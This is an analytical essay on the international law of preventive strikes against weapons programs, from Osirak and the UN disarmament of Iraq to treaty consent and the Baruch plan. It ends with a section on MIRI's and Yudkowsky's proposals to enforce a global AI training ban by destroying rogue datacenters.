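Supporters of a strike can almost always say that things would have been worse without it, and critics can say the opposite. If the target never gets a bomb, supporters credit the strike, while critics reply that the program was failing anyway. If the target redoubles its efforts, supporters answer that it would have done so regardless. Archives and interviews can make some of these claims much less plausible, as they have for the 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, but they cannot prove what would have happened without the strike.

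Judging strikes by their results also makes legitimacy depend on luck. Suppose two governments each have evidence giving a 30 per cent chance that a suspicious building is a weapons plant, and both bomb. One hits a hall full of centrifuges and the other a fertiliser factory. If results decide legitimacy, only the first strike was rightful, although both governments made the same decision on the same evidence. Such a rule would deter hardly any governments from striking, because a government about to bomb usually expects to be proved right.

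A rule that later findings can justify a strike would also have to let them count against one. Anyone who thinks the discoveries of 1991 made the Osirak raid legitimate should accept that the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq counted against the 2003 invasion. Reiter's list of the raid's admirers includes Cheney, Colin Powell and Donald Rumsfeld, who all held senior posts in the administration that invaded Iraq.

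There is little evidence that governments in general come to accept a strike as legitimate in hindsight. The tributes to the Osirak raid came mainly from officials of the United States, Israel's closest ally, and the Security Council has never withdrawn Resolution 487. The IAEA's 2011 finding about Al-Kibar supported Israel's suspicions, yet the Non-Aligned Movement condemned the strike the following year.

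Later findings still help governments check whether an attacker told the truth, and they can reasonably take the answer into account the next time the attacker asks them to trust its intelligence. But those findings are not available to governments judging a strike soon after it happens. The Security Council finished dealing with the Osirak raid in twelve days, and the inspectors who found Iraq's secret program arrived ten years later.

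## Permission in advance from the Security Council or a treaty

A government that wants to attack a weapons program can first seek permission, which could make the attack lawful. That permission can come from the Security Council, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, or from the state that owns the program. Israel had neither when it bombed Osirak and Al-Kibar, and Israel and the United States had neither when they bombed Iran.

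### From finding a threat to authorising force

The Council went through the whole Chapter VII procedure after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

1. On 2 August, the day of the invasion, it found a breach of the peace and demanded that Iraq withdraw (Resolution 660).
2. Four days later it banned almost all trade with Iraq (Resolution 661).
3. On 25 August it allowed navies to stop ships in order to enforce the ban (Resolution 665).
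4. On 29 November it gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave, and authorised the states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if it did not (Resolution 678). Cuba and Yemen voted against, and China abstained.

The Council can authorise force without trying sanctions first. It has no army, because member states never made the agreements required by Article 43 of the Charter to supply one. In practice it authorises states that volunteer, so it matters a great deal how precisely it says what they may do and for how long.

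The Security Council can treat a weapons program as a threat to the peace even if the state running it has not invaded anyone. The Council's members declared in January 1992 that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was such a threat, and the Council repeated this in Resolution 1540 of 2004. Yet it has never authorised force solely to destroy a weapons program. When it imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran in 2006, it specified that it was acting under Article 41, which covers only measures short of force. China and Russia wanted that wording so that nobody could later treat the resolutions as permission to attack.

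They had some reason to be careful. In March 2011 the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians in Libya, with Russia and China abstaining. NATO's bombing then helped rebels overthrow the government. When states stretch one permission, they make the next one harder to get. Russia complained that NATO had gone beyond its mandate, and cited Libya that October when it vetoed a resolution on Syria.

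### Disarming Iraq under Resolution 687

The Council has used its powers against weapons programs most fully in Iraq, after the coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) required Iraq to accept the destruction, removal or "rendering harmless" of all its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the laboratories and factories used to develop and make them. Iraq also had to give the IAEA control of any weapons-usable nuclear material. It had 15 days to declare what it owned. A new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, would then inspect the declared sites and any others it chose. The ban on Iraq's exports would stay until the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this.

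The formal ceasefire depended on Iraq's acceptance, which came on 6 April 1991. Iraq's disarmament therefore had the Council's authority and Iraq's consent, although Iraq had just lost a war and did not consent freely. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if one side obtained it by using force in violation of the UN Charter, but the Council had authorised the coalition's use of force. Iraq's consent was also not strictly necessary, since all UN members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions.

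The *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, describes this as the first international inspection regime with authority to destroy a country's chemical, biological and missile programs. Inspectors could enter any place without notice, copy documents, take samples and fly over the country. Iraq had to hand over its chemical and biological weapons for disposal and destroy its missiles while inspectors watched. According to the IAEA, its director general, Hans Blix, set up a special team for the nuclear work within two weeks of the resolution.

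*Nearly half a million liters of chemical warfare agents destroyed* reports that about 100 experts from 23 countries oversaw the disposal of more than 480,000 litres of Iraq's chemical agents and over 28,000 chemical munitions in two years. In 1996 UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main factory for biological agents, which the coalition had not bombed in 1991 because it did not know the factory's purpose. An IAEA report summarises 29 nuclear inspection campaigns. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, which later examined the 2003 invasion, records that the agency found no indication that Iraq had made more than a few grams of weapons-usable nuclear material, or that it could still make a useful amount.

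Iraq resisted for most of this time. According to a United Nations chronology, Iraqis fired warning shots in June 1991 to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying calutrons, machines for enriching uranium. That September, inspectors found documents about the nuclear weapons program and refused to give them up, so Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days. Iraq let them leave with the documents after the Council's president threatened enforcement.

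In January 1993 Iraq stopped UNSCOM from using its own aircraft. The Council called this a material breach of the ceasefire and twice warned of "serious consequences". American, British and French aircraft then bombed southern Iraq, and the United States fired cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah, a factory near Baghdad that had made equipment for the nuclear program. Iraq then agreed to let UNSCOM use its aircraft.

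The attack on Zaafaraniyah is probably the closest any state has come to striking a weapons site under a Council mandate. UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali said after the first air raid that the attackers had a mandate under Resolution 678 because Iraq had violated the ceasefire. This is debatable, since the Council had threatened consequences without saying that anyone could bomb. The Council did not condemn the attacks, but all three attackers could have vetoed a condemnation.

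Force did not always help the inspectors. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days over its obstruction of inspections, despite strong objections from Russia and China. Iraq then kept the inspectors out for almost four years. UNMOVIC found that monitoring had stopped banned missile projects, and that Iraq resumed such work only while the inspectors were away.

The process was also slow and did not settle every doubt. Iraq denied for four years that it had a biological weapons program, according to the Arms Control Association, and in 1998 it still could not account for thousands of chemical warheads. Many of UNSCOM's experts stayed on their own governments' payrolls, and American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Saddam Hussein. UNMOVIC hired most of its inspectors as UN staff and accepted intelligence from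 governments without sharing any in return.

By the 2003 invasion, inspections, sanctions and Iraq's own secret destruction of weapons had disarmed the country more thoroughly than most governments believed.

### What the veto protects

The Council could disarm Iraq because no permanent member was willing to protect it. The Soviet Union had sold Iraq arms for years, but it voted for Resolution 678. China and Russia, however, have protected North Korea. In May 2022 they vetoed new sanctions over its missile tests, although the other thirteen members voted in favour. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the existing sanctions.

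Permanent members can also use the veto to protect themselves. In 1986 Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance with the International Court of Justice's judgment against the United States, and the United States vetoed the text. The Council could not authorize a strike on an American, British, Chinese, French or Russian weapons program without that country's agreement. Kirgis explains that this will not change soon because an amendment to the Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members (Article 108), and none of them is likely to give up its veto.

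However, the veto helps prevent war between the great powers. The political scientist Inis Claude compared it to "a fuse in an electrical circuit" (quoted in Buchanan and Keohane 2004, *The Preventive Use of Force*). When the great powers are in sharp conflict, it is safer for the Council to stop working than to authorise some of them to fight another. Without the veto, the Council could authorise a strike on a Russian reactor, which would be legal but might start a nuclear war.

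A veto can also keep a permission in force. The Council had to agree to lift the export ban on Iraq, so either the United States or Britain could block that alone. States that want a mandate to end have to write an expiry date into it at the start.

If a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter under its 1950 resolution *Uniting for Peace*. But the Assembly can only recommend action, and the resolution mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, not for a weapons program that is only a threat.

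### What a treaty can permit

The other source of permission is consent, which governments can give in a treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no rights or obligations for a state outside it unless that state agrees. Suppose 150 countries signed a treaty allowing its members to bomb any undeclared reactor. Article 2(4) of the Charter would still fully protect a country that had not signed, so bombing its reactor would be as illegal as before, even if the members had promised not to criticise one another for it.

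A treaty rule can eventually bind states that haven't joined the treaty if it becomes customary law. But the international community as a whole would have to accept a new exception to the ban on force, and a country with an undeclared reactor would presumably oppose one, as would its allies.

The Council can also make demands of states that have not joined a treaty. India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they did not break it when they tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The Council condemned the tests anyway and demanded that both countries stop. In Resolution 1540, the Council ordered all states, whatever treaties they had joined, to help keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists.

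A treaty also cannot override the Charter, even between the states that joined the treaty. Under Article 103, a UN member's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other international agreement. Libya tested this rule in 1992, when the Council ordered it to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya argued that an aviation treaty let it try them at home. The International Court of Justice refused to protect Libya from the order while the case continued, because the Council's decision appeared to prevail over the treaty.

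The third limit is the strictest. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggressive force, when the parties make it (Article 53 of the Vienna Convention). An agreement between two governments to invade a third country would therefore be void.

A treaty might still permit force, because governments can lawfully invite foreign armies in. France sent troops to Mali in January 2013 because Mali's government asked for help against jihadist groups. The usual explanation is that the Charter bans force against another state, and France was not using force against Mali. Consent puts such an operation outside the ban, so it needs no exception.

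Consent by treaty works well if the government still agrees on the day of the strike, but is harder to apply if it agreed ten years ago and now objects. Some lawyers think a state can commit itself in advance on this subject as on any other, and stays bound until it leaves the treaty by the proper procedure. Others think the consent must still exist when the attack takes place, because otherwise it is force against an unwilling state, which no treaty can permit. I have found no ruling that settles the matter.

 

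The disagreement matters for weapons programs because, if consent can be revoked at any time, a government with a secret plant can withdraw it as soon as inspectors come close.

### Two treaties that tried it

When Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960, it signed a Treaty of Guarantee with Britain, Greece and Turkey. The three guarantors promised to consult one another if anyone broke the constitutional settlement between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. If they could not act together, Article IV reserved to each of them "the right to take action" with the sole aim of restoring that settlement. The article does not say whether "action" includes military force.

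The parties were arguing about this within four years. After fighting broke out between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, Cyprus told the Security Council in 1964 that the article could not permit force and would conflict with the Charter if it did. Turkey disagreed. The Council noted both positions and sent peacekeepers.

On 15 July 1974 officers backed by the military government in Athens overthrew the president of Cyprus, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey consulted Britain, which declined to join in, and then landed troops on 20 July, citing Article IV. This was the strongest case for invoking the treaty, since the coup had plainly broken the settlement, but the Council demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention that same day. The coup's leaders fell within days, but Turkey attacked again in August and took more than a third of the island, where its troops remain. The Council formally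 disapproved of the "unilateral military actions" against Cyprus.

Cyprus shows the danger of letting one guarantor decide for itself whether someone has broken the treaty and how much force to use. The force used there divided the island, which could hardly restore a constitution under which both communities governed it together. The case does not prove that advance consent is legally worthless, because the Council never ruled that Article IV was void or that it excluded force.

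The African Union's founding treaty, the Constitutive Act of 2000, is better drafted. Article 4(h) gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Assembly of heads of state decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, so no neighbour can invoke the article alone. A state leaving the Union must give a year's notice and remains bound during that year. Morocco had not consented to such intervention until it joined in 2017.

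The Union has never used Article 4(h). It came closest in December 2015, when its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, where political violence had killed hundreds. The council threatened to invoke Article 4(h) if Burundi refused the troops. Burundi's president said his country would fight them, and in January 2016 the heads of state decided not to send a force without his agreement. Burundi had consented by treaty, but the other governments were unwilling to act on that consent if it meant fighting Burundi's army.

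Article 4(h) may also conflict with Article 53 of the Charter, which forbids regional organisations to take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation. Supporters of Article 4(h) answer that an intervention is not enforcement if the member state has consented to it. The African Union was more cautious in 2005, when it accepted that the Council should approve interventions but said that approval could come afterwards in urgent cases.

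### The Baruch plan

The most ambitious attempt to combine a weapons treaty with punishment came much earlier, in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and would inspect everything else. Baruch wanted immediate and certain punishment for offences such as building a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. He also insisted that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

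The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Five days later, the Soviet Union, which had no bombs yet, proposed that a treaty ban nuclear weapons first, with all existing bombs destroyed within three months. Its representative, Andrei Gromyko, rejected any change to the veto.

That December the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The talks had failed by the time the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

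The veto was only one reason for the failure. Stalin wanted a bomb, and the plan required letting foreign inspectors roam a very secretive country. The Soviet Union would also have had to stop its research while the United States kept its monopoly for an unspecified time. Dean Acheson, an American official who had overseen an earlier version of the plan, thought the language about punishment added nothing and would ruin any chance of Soviet agreement. If a great power began building bombs in defiance of everyone else, punishing it would mean a major war, with or without a veto. He thought international control was valuable mainly because it would give other countries early warning.

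Governments have since found a way to restore UN sanctions without risking a veto. When the Council endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran in July 2015 (Resolution 2231), it agreed that any participant in the deal could report a serious violation. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so Iran's supporters on the Council could not block the sanctions by themselves. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China denied that this was valid. The permanent members had accepted the procedure in advance, for one country and a limited period, but they have never accepted anything like it for the use of force.

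### Enforcing the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is much more modest than Baruch's plan, with no penalties and no clause permitting force. A state can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests (Article X). It must explain those events to the other parties and the Security Council but does not need their approval.

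Enforcement comes mainly from the IAEA's statute. If inspectors find a violation, the agency's Board of Governors can order the state to correct it and cut off technical help. The General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights if the Board recommends it. The Board also reports the violation to the Security Council, and only the Council can go further. The other parties to the treaty may respond to a serious breach by suspending the treaty or imposing their own sanctions, but the general law on countermeasures does not let them use force.

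The Council's response to these reports has varied widely.

| State | Reported to the Council | What the Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Condemned the violation and demanded full disclosure, under the existing ceasefire terms |
| North Korea | 1993 | Urged it to stay in the treaty; imposed no sanctions until after missile and nuclear tests in 2006 |
| Libya | 2004 | Welcomed its decision to give up its weapons programs |
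| Iran | 2006 | Demanded that it stop enriching uranium, then imposed sanctions |
| Syria | 2011 | Nothing |

Iraq had just lost a war and Libya was cooperating, so the other three cases are better tests. North Korea's is the most discouraging. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, and the Council imposed no measures for more than three years. Kirgis wrote in 2004 that the Council could treat such a withdrawal as a threat to the peace, and could even authorise force if the state then refused to let inspectors check its past compliance. The law allows this, but the permanent members would have had to agree, and by 2003 North Korea could have done terrible damage to Seoul with conventional artillery.

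Israel and the United States therefore could not justify bombing Iran by pointing to its membership of the treaty. Iran had consented to inspection and to possibly being reported to the Council, but not to an attack.

### Permission with a review afterwards

After the Iraq war, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane tried to design a better system. In *The Preventive Use of Force*, they argued that preventive force could be justified if both its advocates and its opponents were held accountable for what they said. Their scheme has four stages.

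1. A government that wants to act signs a contract with a diverse group of states, accepting a later review and its penalties.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council, which decides whether to authorise force.
3. If it acts, an impartial body investigates afterwards whether its claims were true and reasonable and whether it used proportionate force.
4. The losing side pays. An attacker whose case was false would owe compensation and lose much of its say over any territory it occupied. If the attacker was right, states that had opposed it might have to help pay for reconstruction.

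Buchanan and Keohane anticipated that a powerful country might refuse to pay, so they suggested that it deposit the money beforehand. To stop the country from vetoing an unfavourable report, the Council could agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural, since procedural votes cannot be vetoed.

If the Council blocked the request, the government could take it to a coalition of democratic states with similar rules. This fallback makes the scheme much more effective, because a permanent member's veto would no longer be final. It also departs from existing law, under which a group of democracies has no more authority than any other group to permit an attack on a state outside it.

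If the review had applied to Iraq in 2003, the United States would have had to state its claims about stockpiles formally, and investigators would have found them false. Facing that prospect, the Bush administration might have been more careful, or it might have refused to sign.

Critics have objected to nearly every part of the plan. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005), by the philosopher Steven Lee, makes a moral objection that is hard to meet with any procedure. Anyone who justifies a preventive attack must show why the target is liable to be attacked for aggression it has not committed, and Lee thinks Buchanan and Keohane fail to do so. Buchanan later answered that a state can already be wronging others by putting them at grave risk. That is plausible for a government preparing a surprise attack, but less so for one that has only built an enrichment plant.

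Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, collects several practical objections. Luban repeated his worry about too many wars and pointed out that the necessary institutions do not exist. Richard Tuck, a historian of political thought, doubted that the reviewers could bind powerful states unless they became something like a world government. The lawyer Harold Koh argued that nobody can calculate a proportionate response to a distant threat. Buchanan replied that these were reasons for caution, and that critics ignored how the scheme's incentives would change governments' behavior. Neither side can prove its case until such institutions exist.

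Banta's own objection is that the plan pays too little attention to what happens after a preventive war. Banta concludes that Buchanan and Keohane's rules, if applied to the invasion of Iraq, would probably not have reduced the later suffering enough to make the war proportionate. This objection is strongest against wars to replace a government, because a single raid on a reactor would leave no occupation to manage unless it started a larger war.

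The penalty for wrongly opposing a strike also seems risky. A small country that doubted the evidence might vote yes or abstain because it could not withstand the penalty if it were wrong. The Council would then look more united than it was, and other governments would learn less from its approval.

By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane had themselves become sceptical of the democratic coalition. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* warned that China and Russia would see it as a hostile alliance, and that too few states would accept its authority. It proposed instead that a fragile democracy sign a treaty inviting chosen countries to intervene if a coup overthrew its government or if it could not control mass violence. Nine members of the Security Council could cancel the arrangement, and no member could veto that decision.

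That is advance consent by a government seeking protection from its enemies. A government that joined a weapons treaty with a strike clause would instead be agreeing to an attack on its own facilities if it cheated. Buchanan and Keohane thought that even their protective arrangement must be "revocable at will by legitimate governments", because most states would otherwise regard it as incompatible with sovereignty. They made an exception for people who had seized power in the coup that the treaty was meant to reverse. A legitimate government that decided to build a forbidden weapon would not fall under that exception, so it could cancel its consent before it started work.

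## Proposals to destroy datacenters that break an AI agreement

Some AI researchers want governments to ban the largest AI training runs worldwide and, as a last resort, to destroy any datacenter used to break the ban. They think an agreement on advanced AI would need to allow such strikes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not let its members bomb reactors, whether in other member countries or in countries that never joined.

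### Why ban training, and why watch datacenters

Companies train modern AI systems by using specialised chips to process vast amounts of data and gradually adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Engineers do not choose the weights, so they cannot simply look up why a system behaves as it does or give it a particular goal by hand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that this method may produce a superintelligence, an AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task, before anyone knows how to make one safe. It might then kill everyone, either to stop people from interfering or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

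Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and that governments tolerate nothing close to that risk from nuclear power. But in a 2023 survey they cite, only 38 per cent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction would still be far worse than the risks governments usually regulate.

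Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so MIRI wants training to stop well short of that point. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares continuing to driving towards a cliff in fog.

Enforcement would focus on datacenters because large training runs need equipment that is hard to hide. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Scher estimates that about three factories in the world make the most important component. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about as much power as a home, so a datacenter with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town and is much easier to find than a small site.

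### Yudkowsky's article in TIME

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, replied in TIME that this was far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would shut down the large chip clusters and limit the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the limit as methods improved. They would also track every chip sold and make multinational agreements to stop the work from moving abroad.

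Yudkowsky then wrote that if intelligence showed "a country outside the agreement" was building a cluster, governments should be "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing human extinction from AI mattered more than preventing an all-out nuclear war, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

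Some readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to join the agreement. He answered on Twitter that he meant conventional strikes and still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. The risk he meant was that the other country might retaliate with nuclear weapons. He thought the allies should destroy the datacenter even if its owner had such weapons and threatened to use them.

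Yudkowsky gave a second reason for spelling this out. Suppose that Britain, China and the United States believe a Russian datacenter could kill everyone, and that they will bomb it whatever Russia threatens. If Russia wrongly expects them to back down, it may build the datacenter and start a war that neither side wanted. Yudkowsky thought governments should therefore announce in advance what would lead them to use force, even if their fears about AI turned out to be mistaken. He blamed both world wars on a lack of such clarity. The Second World War is a poor example, because an announcement deters only governments that believe it, and Hitler invaded Poland even though Britain and France had publicly promised in March 1939 to defend it.

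### Is attacking a non-party enforcement?

Treaties bind only the states that join them, so one reader who discussed the article on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that attacking non-members "is not a treaty enforcement mechanism". Calling such an attack enforcement makes it sound like a response to a broken promise, but a country that never joined the treaty has not broken one.

Another reader replied that if a country stayed out of the Biological Weapons Convention and openly made biological weapons, the convention's members would surely respond, perhaps with force. They probably would, but the convention only lets them complain to the Security Council and gives them no right to attack. The reader also made a better point, that governments would try diplomacy and sanctions before bombing anyone, and that most small countries would probably give in if the great powers had agreed on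 a ban.

Yudkowsky conceded most of the objection. He agreed that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and said it would be extraordinary for an alliance to openly plan to strike a country that hadn't signed. He thought such an alliance was necessary because a plan that needed every country's signature could never work. He also cited the Osirak raid as a precedent, and suggested that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. Later research on Iraq's program makes that doubtful. The raid is even weaker as a legal precedent, because the Security Council unanimously condemned it.

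### Would the threat work?

Other critics doubted that the policy would make anyone safer. One imagined China giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI or face airstrikes on Silicon Valley. The US government would almost certainly refuse, because giving in would invite more ultimatums, and it would probably also hide its datacenters and speed up its research. The same critic argued that if most governments feared AI enough to risk nuclear war, they would have many better options, such as cutting off a holdout's supply of chips.

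Few factories make AI chips, so cutting off the supply could work well against a country that has few of them, but it would do less against one that already has a large stock.

The disagreement depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe is. One forum reader thought that risking nuclear war made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, was almost certain of doom, but was insane for anyone who put the chance below 20 per cent. That threshold is probably too high. Suppose a datacenter has a one in a thousand chance of causing human extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, that is 8 million deaths on average. If bombing it has a 1 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, the strike's average toll is 10 million, slightly worse than doing nothing. If the datacenter's chance of causing extinction is one in a hundred, its average toll is 80 million and bombing looks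 much better.

But the calculation should use the danger from one particular datacenter, and the experts' 10 per cent covers all future AI. Someone who accepts that figure may still think any single site adds very little to the risk, particularly if others would soon build the same system elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that the attacker has found the right building and that bombing it removes the danger. On the other side, it leaves out the future generations who would never be born, whom many supporters of a ban consider the main reason extinction would be far worse than a war.

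### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine that the leading powers, including China and Russia, have agreed to stop developing more advanced AI, but another nuclear power thinks the danger is nonsense and starts building a datacenter to continue. They argue that the others should first explain that the datacenter frightens them and ask the country not to build it. The others should also warn that they will otherwise destroy it by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional airstrike, even if the country threatens to answer with nuclear weapons.

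The policy is the same as in 2023, but Yudkowsky and Soares say more about how to treat a country that refuses to join. They say the allies should invite it to join with the same rights and monitoring as every other member, and should not use the crisis to lower its international standing. This would somewhat reassure a government that fears AI restrictions are a trick to keep it weak, but only if it trusted the allies to keep their word.

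### What the MIRI draft would ban

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which turns these ideas into fifteen articles. They have since revised it and present it as an example for governments to negotiate over. Many of its numbers are only best guesses.

The proposals measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform, and measure chip clusters by the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

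| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Report the code and data first, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden, with the same exemptions |
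| Clusters larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025 | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale.

An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second. If training achieves half of that, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is why the draft exempts smaller clusters. But 64 could reach it in a year, and about 780 in a month. At the 2025 price, 780 would cost about $24 million and use as much power as 780 homes. A datacenter that broke the agreement could therefore be a fairly ordinary building, perhaps in the middle of a city, and much harder to identify than a reactor.

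Limits on chips alone would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, two years of progress would let someone do with two H100s what now takes 16, and eventually ordinary home computers would be dangerous. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher called checking such a ban one of the plan's weak points. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, and protect whistleblowers.

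### Steps before force

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement and decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor facilities and collect evidence. An earlier draft relied on a more powerful international agency, modelled on the IAEA, but the current draft leaves more to the two governments and their own intelligence services.

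If one member suspected another of cheating, it could follow these steps:

1. It tells the suspected state and the Executive Council about its concern. The suspected state must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation does not satisfy it, it can ask the Council for help and request an inspection at short notice. If the Council agrees, the suspected state must admit inspectors within 24 hours.
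3. If the Council finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include military attacks.

Scher and colleagues hope this timetable is quick enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they act. But a surprise inspection needs the consent of every Council member, so China could block one in China and the United States could block one in America. This is a serious gap because, although both countries would still have inspectors at declared facilities, surprise visits matter most at secret ones. Governments would have to rely on their own intelligence for those.

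Countries outside the agreement would have no duty to answer questions or admit inspectors. The evidence against them would come mainly from satellites, intercepted messages and informants, as much of the evidence against Iraq did in 2003.

### What Article XII allows

Under Article XII, a member may act if there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the agreement, "is conducting or imminently intends to conduct" forbidden work aimed at superintelligence. It may sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize the chips, or disable or destroy them by military action. Any action must be necessary and proportionate.

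Article XII applies the word "imminently" to a decision to start forbidden work, which might be years away from harming anyone, whereas Webster's test for self-defence requires an imminent attack on the defending state. Scher and colleagues defend this in the first paragraph of the article by citing Article 51 of the UN Charter and adding that self-defence against superintelligence "may require pre-emptive actions", by which they mean preventive ones. Blum argued similarly in 1981 that nuclear weapons had widened the right of self-defence.

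The draft also makes the purpose of the work easy to prove, because unauthorised development that exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Suppose a country outside the agreement uses 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of what DeepSeek-R1 took, to train a model to look for malaria drugs. It could not apply for the medical exemption, because only members may run such projects under supervision. Article XII seems to let any member treat the project as an attempt at superintelligence. The country could avoid this by joining the agreement, which the rule is presumably meant to encourage.

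Outside emergencies, members should try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes this as a duty to exhaust the alternatives, but the article only lists these measures as examples and does not say how long a member must give them to work. The exception for "time-sensitive situations" could cover many cases, since the argument for the agreement is that nobody knows how close the danger is. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving existing chips in place might allow a country to break out quickly and give others little time to respond.

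The article places several limits on the attacker:

- It must not use the threat as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government or seizing resources.
- It must minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves it a lot of discretion.
- It must publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits, explaining the purpose, the targets and the conditions for stopping.
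- It must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, or once the owner has verifiably given up the chips.

The public statement would make any attack openly declared, at least eventually. Other members promise neither to retaliate against an attack that meets the requirements nor to treat it as aggression. The country under attack has made this promise only if it is also a member.

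### Who decides, and who judges afterwards

Under Article XII, any member may decide to attack without the Executive Council's permission, though the Council can recommend an attack. It reviews each action afterwards and can punish a member whose attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed.

But the Council acts by consensus, and the draft has no rule excluding a member from judging its own conduct. The United States or China could apparently block a finding that its own strike was unjustified. This differs from using a veto in the UN Security Council to stop members from authorising force, because the strike would already have happened. The review would mainly restrain countries without a seat. This is why Buchanan and Keohane wanted an impartial body to review preventive attacks.

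A country that has left the agreement can still face Protective Actions, including attack, if it seems to be working on superintelligence. To leave, it must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. These terms are much harsher than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice. Scher and colleagues had North Korea's withdrawal from that treaty in mind, and they acknowledge that sanctions did not stop its nuclear program.

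Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for Article XII, but none fits very well. The Security Council's powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter belong to the Council, not to individual states. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, was a secret operation that neither the United States nor Israel has officially acknowledged, so it would have broken the draft's rule on public statements. After the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025, inspectors could check less than before. Scher and colleagues say they cite precedents to show that such measures are possible, not that the measures work.

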